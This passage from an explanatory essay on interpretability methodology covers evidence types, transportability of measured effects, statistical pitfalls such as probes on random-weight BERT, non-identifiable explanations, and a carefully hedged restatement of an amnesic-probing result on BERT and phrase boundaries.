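The third is the easiest to overlook. For example, the two small networks that illustrated path patching belong to one equivalence class if we can patch only A, but patching a single connection separates them.

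Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Observations show that a state predicts an output, interventions show that changing the state changes the output on average, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular run. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger kind of evidence than the method provided. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, since verbs such as "encodes" can have a weak or a strong meaning. They do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

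They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a precisely specified edit, because we can rerun a network on the same input, changing only one state. A claim such as "the model would have answered differently if it hadn't known that the noun was plural" is harder to verify, because many edits could count as removing that knowledge, and the model's answer may depend on which one we choose.

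An appendix to the same paper shows how easily a claim loses its details. It wrongly says amnesic probing found that removing part of speech had minimal effect on BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues found a loss of 32 points when they removed coarse part of speech and 82 when they removed the finer version. Removing phrase boundaries had almost no effect.

### When does the result transfer to new inputs?

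Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to address transportability, by saying when an effect measured on one set of inputs should hold on another. In the simplest case, the two sets differ only in how often some condition S occurs, and the effect for each value of S is the same in both. We can then calculate the new average by reweighting:

**Effect on new inputs = sum over s of P_new(S = s) × effect when S = s**

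In the switch network, replacing Z lowers accuracy by 50 points when S = 1 and has no effect when S = 0, so the average drop is 5 points if S = 1 on 10% of the inputs. If S = 1 on half of the new inputs, the formula gives an average drop of 25 points. We couldn't have calculated this from the 5-point average alone. If none of the original inputs had S = 1, we would have no measured effect for S = 1 to reweight.

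The effect for each value of S may also change. In the original test, Z was a fair coin flip, so a random replacement was wrong half the time. Suppose Z is 1 on 90% of the new inputs and we draw the replacement from those inputs too. The replacement is then wrong only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and the loss when S = 1 is 18 points instead of 50. If we kept the old replacement distribution, the loss would stay at 50 points. When we make a claim about transfer, we therefore have to say whether the replacement distribution changes along with the test inputs.

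In a real model, researchers seldom know all the conditions that matter. Joshi and colleagues suggest studying cases in which an edit to a model works on some prompts and fails on others, and asking whether the theory could have predicted the failures. They present this as a direction for research, not as something interpretability can already do.

### The statistical argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes similar recommendations on statistical grounds. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. In the paper's equivalent for language models, a probe on a BERT model with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Random layers can preserve differences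 between the input words, so a probe may learn to tell "awful" from "excellent" even though the network has learned nothing.

Comparing a trained network with random ones guards against some of these errors. It doesn't solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. To make this problem precise, the paper describes an interpretability task with three ingredients: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set E of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

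**L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)**

For example, the network with two copies of its input stores them in units A and B and outputs 1 if either unit holds 1. The table compares three explanations of how the network produces its output.

| Question | Actual output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if either is enough |
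|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, with A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, with B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 1, with both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If μ contains only the first two questions, all three explanations have zero error and we can't choose between them. If μ weights all five questions equally, the first two explanations each have an error of 1/5 and the third has none. But if E contains only explanations that name a single unit, the best two are tied at 1/5, so we can't identify one explanation from the evidence, and no permitted explanation is quite right.

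Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain area in mice that is active on both sides before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. The researchers needed both results to see that each side could restore the other's activity.

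Of the two position papers, the one by Joshi and colleagues says more about transfer to new inputs, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more weight on measuring uncertainty and comparing results with those from deliberately meaningless networks or labels. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence about equally well.

### Is use arbitrary?

Although use depends on choices such as the output and the distribution, a researcher can't decide at will whether a piece of information is used. The choices only determine which question the researcher is asking. In the adding network with two outputs, patching A changes output 2 but not output 1, regardless of which output the researcher asks about.

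The network's weights determine its output for every input under every intervention. Each specific claim about use describes part of that behaviour and is true or false regardless of anyone's interests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about explanations in general, calling the search for the best one an "objective inference problem" once μ, E and D are fixed. The evidence may still leave several explanations tied.

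The objection applies more strongly to how researchers choose their questions. Someone could try many metrics and test sets and publish the combination that supports a favourite explanation. The paper says its framework can't prevent this and recommends that researchers report their choices so that readers can judge them. However, removing questions from μ can't rule out an explanation that fits perfectly, so when several explanations fit perfectly, a researcher can't make one of them the only fit by asking fewer questions.

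How large an effect must be to count as use also remains somewhat vague. Harding lets the threshold depend on the purpose of the explanation. The threshold matters less if the effect size is reported alongside that of a control, because readers with different purposes can then apply their own.

### Rewriting the claim about BERT

"BERT does not use phrase boundaries" leaves out almost everything that these standards require. The experiment by Elazar and colleagues supports the following claim about where phrases start:

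Projecting 36 directions out of the last-layer state of uncased BERT-base does not lower its average accuracy at predicting words visible in the input, on text from the English OntoNotes corpus. The directions come from linear classifiers trained one after another to detect the start of a phrase. Training stops when a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class. Accuracy is 94.00% before these directions are removed, 94.21% after, and 93.75% when 36 random directions are removed instead. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.01 whether the removed directions are these or random ones.

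This result could mean that the word-prediction step after the last layer doesn't need phrase starts, or that it needs them in a nonlinear form or only for a few words. Elazar and colleagues treat an effect no larger than the random control's as a lack of evidence for use, which is weaker than evidence that the model never uses the property.

The claim does not hold for hidden words, for which the same kind of erasure slightly lowered accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether it holds for other kinds of text. The claim could be shortened to "BERT does not appear to need linearly decodable phrase boundaries to predict a visible word from its last-layer state," which keeps the most important limits.
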